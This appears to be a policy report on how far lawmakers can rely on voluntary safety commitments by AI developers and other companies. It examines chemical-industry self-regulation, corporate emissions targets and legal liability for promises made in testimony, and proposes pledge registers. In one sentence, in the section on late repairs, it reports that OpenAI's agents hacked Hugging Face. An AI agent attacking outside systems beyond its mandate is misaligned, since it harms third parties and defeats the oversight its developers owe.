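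The chemical industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Firms outside Responsible Care were making progress too, so anyone looking only at members could have given the program too much credit. Studies of AI commitments rarely have a comparison group of non-signatories, because nearly all the leading American developers sign the same documents.

Later estimates for 1988 to 2001, made with methods intended to correct for companies choosing whether to join, showed a worse record on pollution and a better one on safety. By these estimates, members' plants produced about 16 per cent more toxic pollution than comparable plants but had fewer accidents, by 2.99 a year per 100 plants under one method and 0.66 under another. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from its emissions.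 By the same logic, AI developers have a commercial reason to stop rivals stealing their models, whether or not they have promised to, and a weaker one to prevent harms that would fall mainly on other people.

### Outside certification made little difference

King and Lenox thought a programme like Responsible Care might need "informed outsiders" with the power to punish. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. The chemical industry moved in this direction. By 2002, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 it required every participant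 to get outside certification.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared plants inside and outside the programme before and after the change to certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

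Neither result proves that certification did nothing. Emissions vary widely from year to year and accidents are rare, so a small effect could be missed. But both results are evidence against the idea that any outside check is enough. An inspector can certify that a company has a proper system for managing its waste without checking whether the amount of waste has fallen. EY's assessment of Meta's moderation statistics had a similar gap.

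### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies carry out their promises to police themselves. They studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and looked at whether a commitment led to better compliance practices and results. Three conditions mattered:

- Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
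- They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.
- Those with a poor history of compliance were less likely to follow through.

The second finding can be reconciled with the first, and with King's view that the threat of regulation helps, because routine inspection is different from a threat aimed at a particular company. A company that volunteers under such a threat may mainly want it to go away, and is less likely to have meant to change than one that volunteers without it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

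AI developers made their main commitments in less favourable conditions. No regulator monitors their training runs as closely as environmental officials do a heavily regulated factory, and several of the commitments came while governments were openly considering new laws.

The nuclear industry is the most encouraging precedent. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents at American plants. The institute twice passed its own assessment to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear companies were few, and regulation limited competition between them. The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely, and no regulator with comparable powers oversees them.

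### The argument for distrust

Put together, the cases and the research support an argument in four steps:

1. Companies have done worst on promises that were expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to see.
2. Many AI safety commitments are expensive and hard to see.
3. Nobody can enforce them any better than the earlier promises.
4. Lawmakers should therefore rely on them very little unless someone independent checks them.

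Each of the first three steps is open to serious objections, and the third is already out of date in some places.

### Did expensive, hidden promises really do worst?

Biased case selection could explain the pattern in the table. A promise about conduct the public can't see tends to attract attention only when something has gone wrong, while anyone can notice when a visible feature arrives on time.

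The best available correction for choosing cases by their outcome comes from a different kind of corporate promise, targets for cutting carbon emissions. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) started with a list of 1,041 companies that had set targets for 2020, then checked what happened to all of them. However, the companies had volunteered for the database and reported their own figures.

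| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared without a reported outcome | 320 | 31% |

Most companies hit their emissions targets, so a collection of broken promises makes corporate promises in general look worse than they are. But the reported failures don't include every miss, because another 320 targets disappeared without a reported result. Companies replaced some of these with more ambitious targets, while companies that were falling behind seem to have quietly dropped others. Where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from a company's disclosed emissions, 63 per cent had missed. If that rate held for all 320, about 28 per cent of all targets would have been missed, more than three times the share companies reported.

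The study also found that news outlets covered 48 of the 633 successes, or 8 per cent, but only 3 of the 88 failures, or 3 per cent, so the press may not mainly notice failure. Technology companies under investigation by Congress attract far more scrutiny than a typical manufacturer with a carbon target, so their failures may be easier to find. But for promises that get little attention, selective coverage could make companies look better than they are.

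The objection therefore defeats any claim about how often companies break promises that are expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check. It is weaker against the claim that outsiders have little evidence of companies keeping such promises, and lawmakers need that evidence to decide how far to rely on them.

A second objection is that companies may misjudge what they can do. TikTok and Anthropic, for example, may have underestimated how hard their promises would be to keep. Accountable Tech made a stronger charge in a press statement before the Senate's 2023 AI meetings, accusing technology executives of making "promises they have no intention of keeping", but the record rarely supports that charge.

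Honest error is a good defence against an accusation of lying, but it doesn't make a promise more dependable. A lawmaker who postponed a bill because of Anthropic's pledge to pause would be in the same position whatever the company's motives. AI developers may also be more prone to honest error than most companies, because they promise to control systems that don't yet exist.

### Are AI developers a different kind of company?

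Some AI safety commitments, such as publishing a safety framework or appointing an auditor, take little money or time and are easy to verify. Protecting a model from theft, reserving computing power for safety research and refusing to train a model that is too dangerous are much harder to verify, and each takes money or time away from competing with other companies. These harder commitments would also do the most to prevent a disaster, since a published framework makes people safer only if the company follows it.

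Defenders of the AI developers can reply that a record drawn largely from social media companies is a poor guide to AI companies. Facebook's revenue depended on users' attention, which its safety features might reduce. OpenAI and Anthropic have presented safety as central to their purpose, and many of their staff joined because of it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that concern for safety, or at least fear of the consequences, can outweigh the wish to launch on schedule.

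This is a fair reason to judge companies one by one, and Short and Toffel's finding about past compliance supports doing so. But the argument has limited force. Meta and Google, which own the platforms in the earlier cases, are also leading AI developers. Anthropic withdrew the most ambitious safety promise in the record despite good intentions, partly because rivals would carry on without it. Joining a voluntary scheme is also weak evidence of good motives. Dirtier chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, perhaps because they had the most to gain from its reputation.

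### Is enforcement still as weak?

Voluntary agreements vary in what happens to a company that ignores them. Bryden et al. (2012) reviewed 47 papers on agreements between governments and businesses. These ranged from agreements in which companies chose their own targets and risked little to ones that threatened severe sanctions for falling short, usually a new law or a tax. The White House accord of September 2026 is near the weak end of that range.

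Legislators have turned some AI commitments into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Some of the Seoul signatories are therefore now legally required to publish the frameworks they promised.

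The strongest objection to the argument for distrust is that a voluntary commitment can serve as the first draft of a law, giving legislators a text that companies have already said they can accept. Enforcement is also no longer uniformly as weak as it was when Zuckerberg testified in 2018.

People are starting to use these powers. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a coding model. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over models that had allegedly acted without "proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps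 News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). It is too early to know whether the watchdog's allegation or the lawsuit will lead to a penalty.

The new laws still leave large gaps. The maximum fine for one violation would pay for fewer than two engineers at the cost per engineer that Senator Blumenthal's figures implied for Meta, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Because companies write the frameworks themselves, the penalty also gives them a reason to promise less. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. A rule that companies must follow their frameworks also doesn't cover promises made outside them, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power.

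### Can reputation do the job of a regulator?

Fear of embarrassment could in principle keep companies honest without fines, but companies that missed their carbon targets suffered little for it on average. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices, decline in media coverage, drop in environmental ratings or increase in shareholder pressure after a missed target. Announcing a target, however, had improved both media coverage and ratings.

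Publicity was rare but seemed to matter. After headlines about missed targets at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, their share prices fell by 5.8 and 4.2 per cent relative to the levels expected from market movements. Two cases are weak evidence, but companies that received more media coverage of their emissions were also more likely to meet their targets and less likely to let them disappear.

AI developers are in the news constantly, so reputation probably restrains them more than it restrained most of the companies in the study. But it can only do so when outsiders learn of a failure. The press reported only three of the missed carbon targets, and the companies had acknowledged all three. Of the sustainability reports that Jiang and colleagues found from companies that missed their targets, two-thirds did not acknowledge the failure. Openness can therefore damage a company's reputation. Anthropic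 drew a public protest when it announced that it was dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI has published no figures on its computing power pledge, which makes a similar protest harder to organise.

Reputational pressure is thus a reasonable ground for trusting visible commitments but not hidden ones. It can also encourage companies to work on their image. King and Lenox made this point about the chemical industry, whose trade body had set out to repair its members' shared reputation and could do so partly by changing what people thought of them.

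### How much reliance is left?

The record supports relying on some commitments but not others. Lawmakers can give weight to a commitment that has a date and a visible result, or that a law now backs with penalties. They should give little weight to one that is expensive to keep, hard for outsiders to observe and unenforced, even if the company has a good record. This is more because evidence is lacking than because bad behaviour has been proven, so a company could make such a commitment more credible by letting outsiders see what it does.

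Certification of the chemical industry made no measurable difference, so having an independent auditor is not enough to make voluntary commitments reliable. The auditor has to test what matters, such as whether a model's safeguards hold, and somebody has to be able to act on a bad result.

### When a repair comes too late

Several companies made good on their earlier promises after a bad start. Equifax seems to have fixed its app, Meta closed a gap that let adults message teenagers, and xAI published its safety framework six months late. Legislators could see what happened, complain and press for changes. This didn't help people who had already been harmed, but it limited how many more were harmed.

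For some of the harms that AI developers have promised to prevent, keeping the promise six months late may be no better than never keeping it, because later fixes wouldn't undo the harm. If someone steals a model's weights, the company can improve its security the next day but can't recall the copies. A pathogen that someone built with a model's help could keep spreading after the developer fixed the model.

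A rate of keeping promises that would be excellent elsewhere can also be too low for AI safety. Suppose five developers each promise never to run a certain dangerous experiment, and each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the promise in any given year. The chance that all five keep it for ten years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 61 per cent, which leaves about a 39 per cent chance of at least one breach. The calculation assumes that the companies' failures are unrelated, and most breaches would probably not end in disaster. Still, a 99 per cent rate, which would be remarkably high for a governing party's election pledges, leaves a substantial risk here.

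Trial and error has a place in AI safety, because many AI harms are reversible and some serious failures will come first in a milder form. Within weeks of its agents hacking Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Corrections of this kind improved some social media products.

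But lawmakers can't count on such a warning before every irreversible harm. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold may not be seriously tested until a model reaches that threshold, with rivals close behind and little time to argue about the wording. For those few commitments, an outside check is useful only if it comes before the company takes the dangerous step.

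## What legal force does a promise made in testimony have?

A company that fails to keep a promise made in testimony usually breaks no law. Answering a legislator's question does not ordinarily create a contract that anyone could sue to enforce. Lying to Congress is a crime, but a broken promise counts as a lie only if the speaker did not mean it at the time. Consumer-protection law has proved more useful against technology companies, because many states can sue over a misleading claim without proving that anyone lied.

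### When misleading Congress is a crime

US prosecutors can choose between three main offences, each of which normally carries up to five years in prison.

| Offence | Oath needed? | What prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Yes | The witness deliberately said something material that he or she did not believe |
| False statements | No | The witness knew that a material statement was false, and made it in an "investigation or review" by a committee |
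| Obstruction of Congress | No | The person obstructed an inquiry for an improper purpose, for example by misleading members or hiding documents |

A statement is material if it could influence the committee's decisions. The statute applies only to an "investigation or review," so it may not cover some routine hearings on bills.

Whether a broken promise is a crime depends on what the witness believed or intended at the hearing, not on what the company did later. Suppose Equifax had missed the January 2018 date that Richard Smith gave the House for its free credit lock. Smith would have committed no crime if he had expected the company to meet that date. If he had known that Equifax had already cancelled the project, he would have been lying about its plans, and an internal email could have proved it.

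Documents written after a hearing are much weaker evidence that a promise was insincere. Even if Facebook's "Re-Scoped Approach" paper shows that the company cut back its investigation of old apps, it does not show that Mark Zuckerberg didn't intend to carry out that investigation when he promised it.

Evasive answers are hard to prosecute as perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, truthfully, that his company had once had one, but he did not mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because it was the questioner's job to press for a clear answer. Members of Congress with five minutes each have little time to do that. An obstruction charge fits this kind of testimony better, since a misleading statement can be enough.

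Prosecutors also generally have only five years from the date of a statement to bring charges. For Zuckerberg's testimony of April 2018, that period ended in April 2023, just as the window for his forecast about hate speech software opened. For Adam Mosseri's testimony about Instagram, it ends in December 2026. A witness who makes an insincere promise about the distant future may therefore be safe from prosecution before anyone can tell that the company has failed to keep it.

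### Few prosecutions, and no known case against a Meta executive

The lawyer P. J. Meitl found in a 2007 *Quinnipiac Law Review* article that courts had convicted only six people of perjury or related offences involving Congress since the 1940s. Prosecutors have won at least three more convictions since then. The baseball player Miguel Tejada pleaded guilty in 2009 to misleading congressional staff, and Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying about a property project in Moscow. In 2019 a jury convicted Roger Stone, a Trump adviser, of obstruction and false statements, though Trump later pardoned him.

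Other prosecutions failed. A jury acquitted the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens in 2012. In November 2025 a judge dismissed charges against James Comey, a former FBI director, because the government had appointed the prosecutor unlawfully. None of these defendants had testified for a technology company.

Witnesses may lie more often than the small number of convictions suggests. Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what a witness knew, and executives usually rehearse with lawyers who know how to avoid a flatly false answer.

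Congress cannot bring criminal charges. A committee can refer a witness to the Justice Department, as the House Judiciary Committee did with Amazon, but the department can ignore the referral. In April 2025 Senator Josh Hawley called Mark Zuckerberg's testimony about Meta's dealings with China "at best highly misleading" and said "we may need to refer" him, according to NOTUS's *Josh Hawley Says Congress Might Refer Mark Zuckerberg to the Justice Department*. Hawley was speaking after a former Meta employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, testified that the company had secretly helped Chinese officials develop censorship tools. Meta called her claims "divorced from reality". No referral or charge appears to have followed.

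### Muslim Advocates v. Zuckerberg

In April 2021 the civil rights group Muslim Advocates sued Facebook, Zuckerberg and three other executives in the District of Columbia's Superior Court. Its *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2021) relied mainly on the District's consumer-protection law, which bans material misrepresentations about goods and services. In effect, the group asked the court to treat testimony about Facebook's safety like an advertisement for Facebook. It also sued for fraud and negligent misrepresentation.

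The suit concerned statements about Facebook's practices. Zuckerberg told senators in 2018, "When we find things that violate our Standards, we remove them." Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, told another committee much the same that year, and other executives repeated the assurance until 2020. Muslim Advocates argued that Facebook routinely left up content it knew broke its rules. The organization's examples included anti-Muslim posts and groups that Professor Megan Squire had reported between 2017 and 2019, and a militia's call to arms that drew 455 user reports before two protesters died in Kenosha, Wisconsin.

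Facebook raised several defences in its *Defendants' Amended Motion to Dismiss Under Rule 12(b)* (2021). The District's attorney general, Karl Racine, answered two of them in a brief supporting the suit. His office summarised the brief in *AG Racine Files Brief Supporting Effort to Hold Facebook Accountable*. Muslim Advocates itself answered the defence about context.

| Facebook's defence | Reply |
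|---|---|
| Section 230 bars the suit, because it is really about other people's posts that Facebook did not remove | Racine: Section 230 does not cover a company's own claims about its service |
| The statements were not misleading in context, because executives also admitted to mistakes | Muslim Advocates: the executives claimed that Facebook removed violations it knew about, and it knowingly left some up |
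| The law covers dealings between merchants and consumers, and Facebook had sold nothing to the group or anyone else | Racine: the law covers any transfer of a service, and users pay with their data |

Facebook also argued that Muslim Advocates could not have relied on the testimony, because the group had kept working with the company after seeing it leave reported posts up. This is a serious objection to the fraud claim, since the group had been reporting bigotry on Facebook for eight years, according to WHYY's *'Stop lying'*, and so knew better than most people how the company handled complaints.

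The dispute over context depends on what it means to "find" a violation. If a reviewer wrongly judged that the rules allowed a reported post, Facebook had not, in its own view, found a violation, and Zuckerberg's sentence was still true. This defence could apply to some of Squire's examples. Facebook defined hate speech as an attack on people, and a group called "Islam is a Cancer" attacked a religion, at least in its name.

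Muslim Advocates had better evidence in the XCheck programme, which the Wall Street Journal revealed after the group had sued. XCheck shielded celebrities, politicians and other prominent users from normal enforcement. A 2019 internal review concluded that "we're not actually doing what we say we do publicly". Because XCheck was a policy of leaving some known violations up, it is much harder to excuse as a series of honest mistakes.

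Techdirt (2021), a technology news site, sided with Facebook's lawyers and thought it awkward to use consumer law against a failure to remove posts. But Racine's distinction between users' posts and executives' claims seems sound, because a court could forbid Facebook from exaggerating its enforcement without telling it which posts to delete. The drawback is that a company could comply by saying less about what it does.

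The court does not appear to have settled any of this. In February 2022, Judge Anthony Epstein heard arguments on Facebook's motion to dismiss and left it undecided, according to Law Street Media's *Judge Hears Dismissal Arguments in Muslim Advocates' Consumer Protection Complaint*. He rejected as moot a separate motion under a law against suits meant to silence public debate. A status hearing was due that April. No final ruling seems to have been reported, and Muslim Advocates' page on the case lists no outcome.

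Government plaintiffs have since got further in the same court. In May 2026, Judge Darlene Soltys refused to dismiss the District's suit against Zuckerberg personally over Cambridge Analytica. She found it sufficiently alleged that he had contributed to misrepresentations about privacy, according to MLex's *DC judge denies Zuckerberg's bid to dismiss DC Cambridge Analytica suit* (2026). Another judge let the District pursue claims that Meta had misled the public about children's safety, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Social Media Addiction Suit In Washington, D.C*.

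Private groups may find it harder to sue in the District of Columbia. In a 2026 case about scam advertisements, Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that users had agreed to bring disputes only in California. Under the District's law, a group can sue on consumers' behalf only if those consumers could bring the suit themselves, so Meta said the group could not sue in Washington. Judges in the same court had accepted similar arguments from hotel and car-rental companies, and appeals in two of those cases were pending in June. The District's attorney general has not agreed to Facebook's terms on the public's behalf, so this defence should matter less in the District's own suits.

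### A verdict on Facebook's app investigation

On 25 September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Facebook had misled the public about its investigations into app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Zuckerberg had promised Congress such an investigation in 2018. The verdict is the closest a jury has come to judging that pledge, but Schuettler does not say whether Zuckerberg's testimony was among the deceptive statements.

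The jury counted more than 43 million violations of state law, or about 20 for each of New Mexico's just over two million residents. This suggests that the jury multiplied deceptive statements by the number of people affected. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would exceed $200 billion. The judge, who was due to hear arguments on 1 October, could set a much lower figure. Facebook's lawyers had called the evidence outdated, and Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

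Schuettler also reported that the state had failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, which were similar to the statements in the Muslim Advocates suit. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports instead that the jury found 26 wilful lies, including some about hate speech and misinformation. The verdict form would show which report is right.

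### Does the right to petition protect false testimony?

When parents sued Zuckerberg over harm to their children, his lawyers offered a broader defence. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, they argued in filings in December 2023 and January 2024 that the First Amendment, which protects the right to petition the government, also shielded his statements to Congress from liability, even if they were false.

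Blumenthal said the lawyers were claiming "a constitutional right to lie to Congress". That overstates their argument, because they were resisting a civil suit and a lying witness could still face criminal charges. But prosecutions are so rare that immunity from civil suits would remove most of the practical risk of lying. In 2024 the judge dismissed the parents' claims against Zuckerberg personally, while suits against Meta continued.

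The defence draws on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), truckers accused railroads of running a deceptive publicity campaign to win laws that would hurt trucking. The court held that antitrust law did not forbid companies to campaign for such laws, even with dishonest tactics. *Pennington* (1965) extended the rule to lobbying of executive officials, and lower courts have since applied it outside antitrust law.

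The doctrine makes sense because many people would be afraid to lobby if a company could be liable for every disputed claim it made while arguing for or against a bill. But the right to petition has limits. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to give absolute immunity to a man accused of libelling a candidate for public office in letters to President Reagan.

It is also debatable whether all testimony is petitioning. Sam Altman was asking the government to act when he urged senators to create a licensing agency, but an executive who tells a committee how the company removes posts or designs an app may simply be answering a question.

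Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the Noerr-Pennington defence in a suit by 29 states against Meta over harm to young users. The states cited Mosseri's 2021 statement to Congress that "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive", and testimony from Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, that she disagreed with calling the products addictive. Meta argued that the doctrine protected statements to Congress because the hearings were meant to shape legislation. The states replied that Meta had not identified any particular bill it was trying to influence.

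On 29 June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Meta's argument in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge noted that Meta needed evidence that it had been seeking something from Congress, but she based her ruling mainly on the states' evidence that Meta had spread the same messages to the public outside the hearings. She wrote that such statements "cannot be immunized by simultaneously repeating them to Congress".

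That reasoning leaves open what happens when a company makes a claim only in testimony, and the ruling does not bind other judges. Still, large companies usually want the public to hear their assurances, so the reasoning would cover many important promises.

Meta's other defences failed at this stage too:

- Meta argued that statements to Congress were not part of trade or commerce. The judge had already held that users trade their data for the service, and left Meta free to argue at trial that particular statements were not aimed at consumers.
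- Meta called some statements protected opinions, including Mosseri's. She ruled that a jury could see them as commercial speech meant to reassure customers, which the First Amendment does not protect if it is misleading.
- Meta dismissed 62 statements as "puffery", meaning vague boasts that no reasonable person would rely on. She accepted that some might be, but thought that others could deceive in context.

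The puffery defence gives companies a reason to prefer vague assurances. Davis's claim that Facebook was "investing heavily" in children's safety is easier to defend as a boast than a promise to hire 84 engineers would be.

The states had collected more than 100 allegedly deceptive statements, but neither side had given the judge a definitive list, so she did not rule on individual ones. In August 2026, soon after the trial began, Meta settled claims by 47 states, agreeing to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Mosseri had just started testifying, and Zuckerberg never took the stand. The trial ended without a jury deciding whether the statements to Congress were deceptive.

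### When investors can sue

Shareholders can sue a listed company if it knowingly or recklessly misled the market about something important and they lost money as a result. Testimony can be part of the evidence, because investors follow hearings. Frances Haugen's lawyers made this argument in their complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission about Facebook.

Companies can generally defeat a private investor suit over a forward-looking statement, such as a promise, if they gave specific warnings with it or if the investors cannot show that the speaker knew it was false. This protection does not cover claims about the present, so an executive who says "we will audit these apps" is safer than one who later says "we are auditing them" after the work has stopped.

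In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's case over its warning to investors that outsiders might misuse its data, when it already knew that this had happened. Investors had sued on 20 March 2018, three days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. An appeals court let part of their suit proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the next year without deciding the question.

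The investors' *Fourth Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Facebook discovered its own decisions had led to the data harvest, because it had let Aleksandr Kogan's company break its policies. The case was still open in July 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. It had not reached a verdict in seven years, even though the investors could afford good lawyers.

### Contempt of Parliament

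In Britain, MPs themselves decide whether a witness has misled a select committee. Deliberately misleading a committee is a contempt of Parliament, and a witness who lies under oath also risks prosecution for perjury, though committees hardly ever use oaths. As in the United States, an executive who sincerely makes a promise and then fails to keep it has not misled anyone.

The House of Commons used this power in 2016 against Colin Myler, a former editor of the *News of the World*, and Tom Crone, the paper's former legal manager. Both had given evidence to the Commons culture committee in 2009 about phone hacking at the paper. The Committee of Privileges, which investigates contempts, concluded that they had misled MPs about what they knew of other employees' involvement. It did not make the same finding against News International, Rupert Murdoch's British newspaper company, where both men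 had been executives.

The Commons endorsed the findings in October 2016 and formally admonished both men, but imposed no other punishment. The House last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, and its power to do either today is doubtful. The process took seven years from the hearing, partly because MPs waited for criminal trials over the hacking to finish.

British courts can do little to enforce promises made to Parliament. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 provides that proceedings in Parliament "ought not to be impeached or questioned" in any court, and this covers evidence to select committees. A claimant can use the official record to prove what an executive said, but cannot ask a judge to find that it was false or insincere. A British version of the Muslim Advocates suit would therefore fail if it relied on testimony alone. The same rule covers what OpenAI,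 Anthropic, Google and Meta told MPs in October 2026.

The protection does not extend to what a witness says elsewhere. In *Buchanan v Jennings* (2004), a New Zealand case, the Privy Council held that an MP could be liable for defamation after telling a journalist that he stood by a statement he had made in Parliament. The court could look at the original words to establish what he had repeated. Gonzalez Rogers reached a similar result through different reasoning in Meta's case. In either country, someone suing over a false assurance would do better to start with the company's press releases than with its testimony.

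## How could legislatures verify that pledges are kept?

Lawsuits over misleading assurances take years and start only after someone suspects the company. A legislature could find out much sooner whether a pledge was kept by writing it down, setting a date to check it, and having someone outside the company examine the evidence. India's Parliament already does much of this with ministers' promises, and a US congressional office does so with recommendations to federal agencies.

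### How India's Parliament tracks ministers' promises

Each house of India's Parliament has a Committee on Government Assurances. In the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, staff scan debates for any government statement that implies further action, according to The News Minute's *Unfulfilled promises*. Even phrases such as "under consideration" typically count.

The ministry then has three months to act. If it needs longer, it must ask the committee for an extension, and if it cannot deliver, it must ask the committee to drop the promise. These rules appear in the Lok Sabha Committee on Government Assurances' *Review of Pending Assurances Pertaining to the Ministry of Consumer Affairs* (2026). Officials keep pursuing promises even when the Lok Sabha, the lower house, dissolves for an election, according to NLC Bharat's *Policy Paper on Government Assurances in Parliament* (2024). In the US Congress,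 by contrast, a new committee chair has no duty to follow up on what a company told the previous chair.

The table's figures come from the Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs' *Lok Sabha and Session Wise Report of Assurances in Lok Sabha* and date from about April 2026.

| Lok Sabha session | Promises | Implemented | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 173 | 88 | 51% |
| Late 2024 | 187 | 79 | 42% |
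| Early 2025 | 173 | 65 | 38% |
| Mid-2025 | 132 | 30 | 23% |
| December 2025 | 68 | 6 | 9% |
| Early 2026 | 59 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 792 | 268 | 34% |

Ministries miss the three-month limit most of the time. Half of the oldest promises were still pending after more than a year and a half, and the committee had not dropped any. According to Madhyamam, the committee in the Rajya Sabha counted 699 pending promises across 53 ministries, including 40 that were more than ten years old.

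Some of these promises are still pending only because the paperwork is unfinished. In December 2012 a minister told the Lok Sabha that the government would meet state officials to deal with a shortage of centres where farmers could sell rice to the state. The number of centres has since grown from about 29,000 to more than 50,000. The food ministry first submitted its report on the promise in 2014, but another ministry never presented it to the house, so the promise was still listed as pending in 2026.

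The committee was more useful in a second case. In July 2021 the consumer affairs ministry told the Lok Sabha that it was consulting on changes to the rules for online shopping. More than four years later it had not changed them. The ministry asked the committee to drop the promise, citing other steps it had taken, such as issuing guidelines against 13 kinds of deceptive design. The committee welcomed these steps but told the ministry to change the rules by a definite date or present a report with milestones. A legislature could respond the same way to a company that offers a different safety feature from the one it promised.

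### How Congress's auditors track their recommendations

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracks its own recommendations rather than promises. Agencies carry out most of these recommendations. By August 2025 they had implemented about 84 per cent of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report 2025*. Congress and the agencies had fully addressed 1,460 (71 per cent) of 2,049 proposals for reducing overlap and duplication in government, and partly addressed another 130. Across the whole government, the implementation rate for recommendations made five years earlier is 77 per cent, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress.

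The GAO's rates are much higher than India's, but not necessarily because its tracking works better. Agencies had five years or more to act on some recommendations, while the oldest promises in the Indian table were less than two years old. The GAO also chooses what to recommend, and may avoid proposals that an agency would never accept. A pledge register should copy one difference: the GAO, not the agency, decides when a recommendation is complete.

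Since 2019, a US law has required each agency to list in its annual budget request every public recommendation from the Government Accountability Office or an inspector general that has been open for more than a year. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 767 in its *FY 2025 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*, along with 26 that were closed that year without action because the department disagreed with them or they no longer applied. Agencies must therefore disclose publicly when they drop a recommendation.

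A list of unfinished items can also get shorter when items are removed without being completed. In April 2025 the GAO had 30 priority recommendations for the Energy Department. Legis1 reported that the department completed five and that two others lost their priority status.

### A register of company pledges

A committee could set up a register for companies in five steps:

1. Two members of staff separately mark the pledges in the transcript, the written statement and the answers to written questions, then settle their differences. The election researchers found it harder to agree on what a party had promised than on whether it had delivered.
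2. The committee sends the list to the company, which confirms or corrects the wording. A company that thinks it promised nothing has to say so while members still remember the hearing.
3. Every entry gets a date. If the witness did not offer one, the committee sets a review for a year later.
4. On that date the company sends its evidence, and someone independent grades the pledge as kept, late, partly kept, broken, withdrawn or impossible to judge.
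5. Old entries stay on the list, with any new wording beside the original.

The committee should list companies' statements about their current practices separately, because it can check them immediately. It should also include small promises in the register, such as Adam Mosseri's promise to get Senator Luján a prompt answer, and set a deadline of perhaps 30 days for each.

None of this requires a new law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee already plans to track commitments and could start with the transcript of its October hearing. In Washington, the GAO would be a better judge than a committee's own staff, because control of a committee can change and a chair may want to embarrass or protect a company.

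Over several years, a register would produce a list of pledges recorded before anyone knew whether they would be kept, which the cases in the public record cannot provide. Its main drawback is that executives might respond by promising less. India's broad definition would make this worse, because a witness's statement that a feature was "under consideration" would count as a promise. The stricter definition that political scientists use for election pledges would keep the register shorter and easier to grade.

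### Turning a vague pledge into a checkable one

Suppose an executive tells a committee, "We are committed to devoting significant computing power to AI safety." This invented statement resembles OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which included a number but still had several loopholes. The committee could ask for seven additions to the statement in a written question after the hearing.

| Element | What the company would add | Way out that it closes |
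|---|---|---|
| Quantity | At least 10 per cent | "Significant" could mean any amount |
| Baseline | Of all the computing power, owned or rented, that the company uses for research and training in the same quarter | A fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the company grows |
| Deadline | In every quarter from January 2028 to December 2030 | The company could leave the work until the end |
| Measurer | An auditor chosen by the legislature's audit office | The company could grade itself |
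| Data access | Records of every computing job, and interviews with the researchers who ran them | The auditor could see only totals that the company had prepared |
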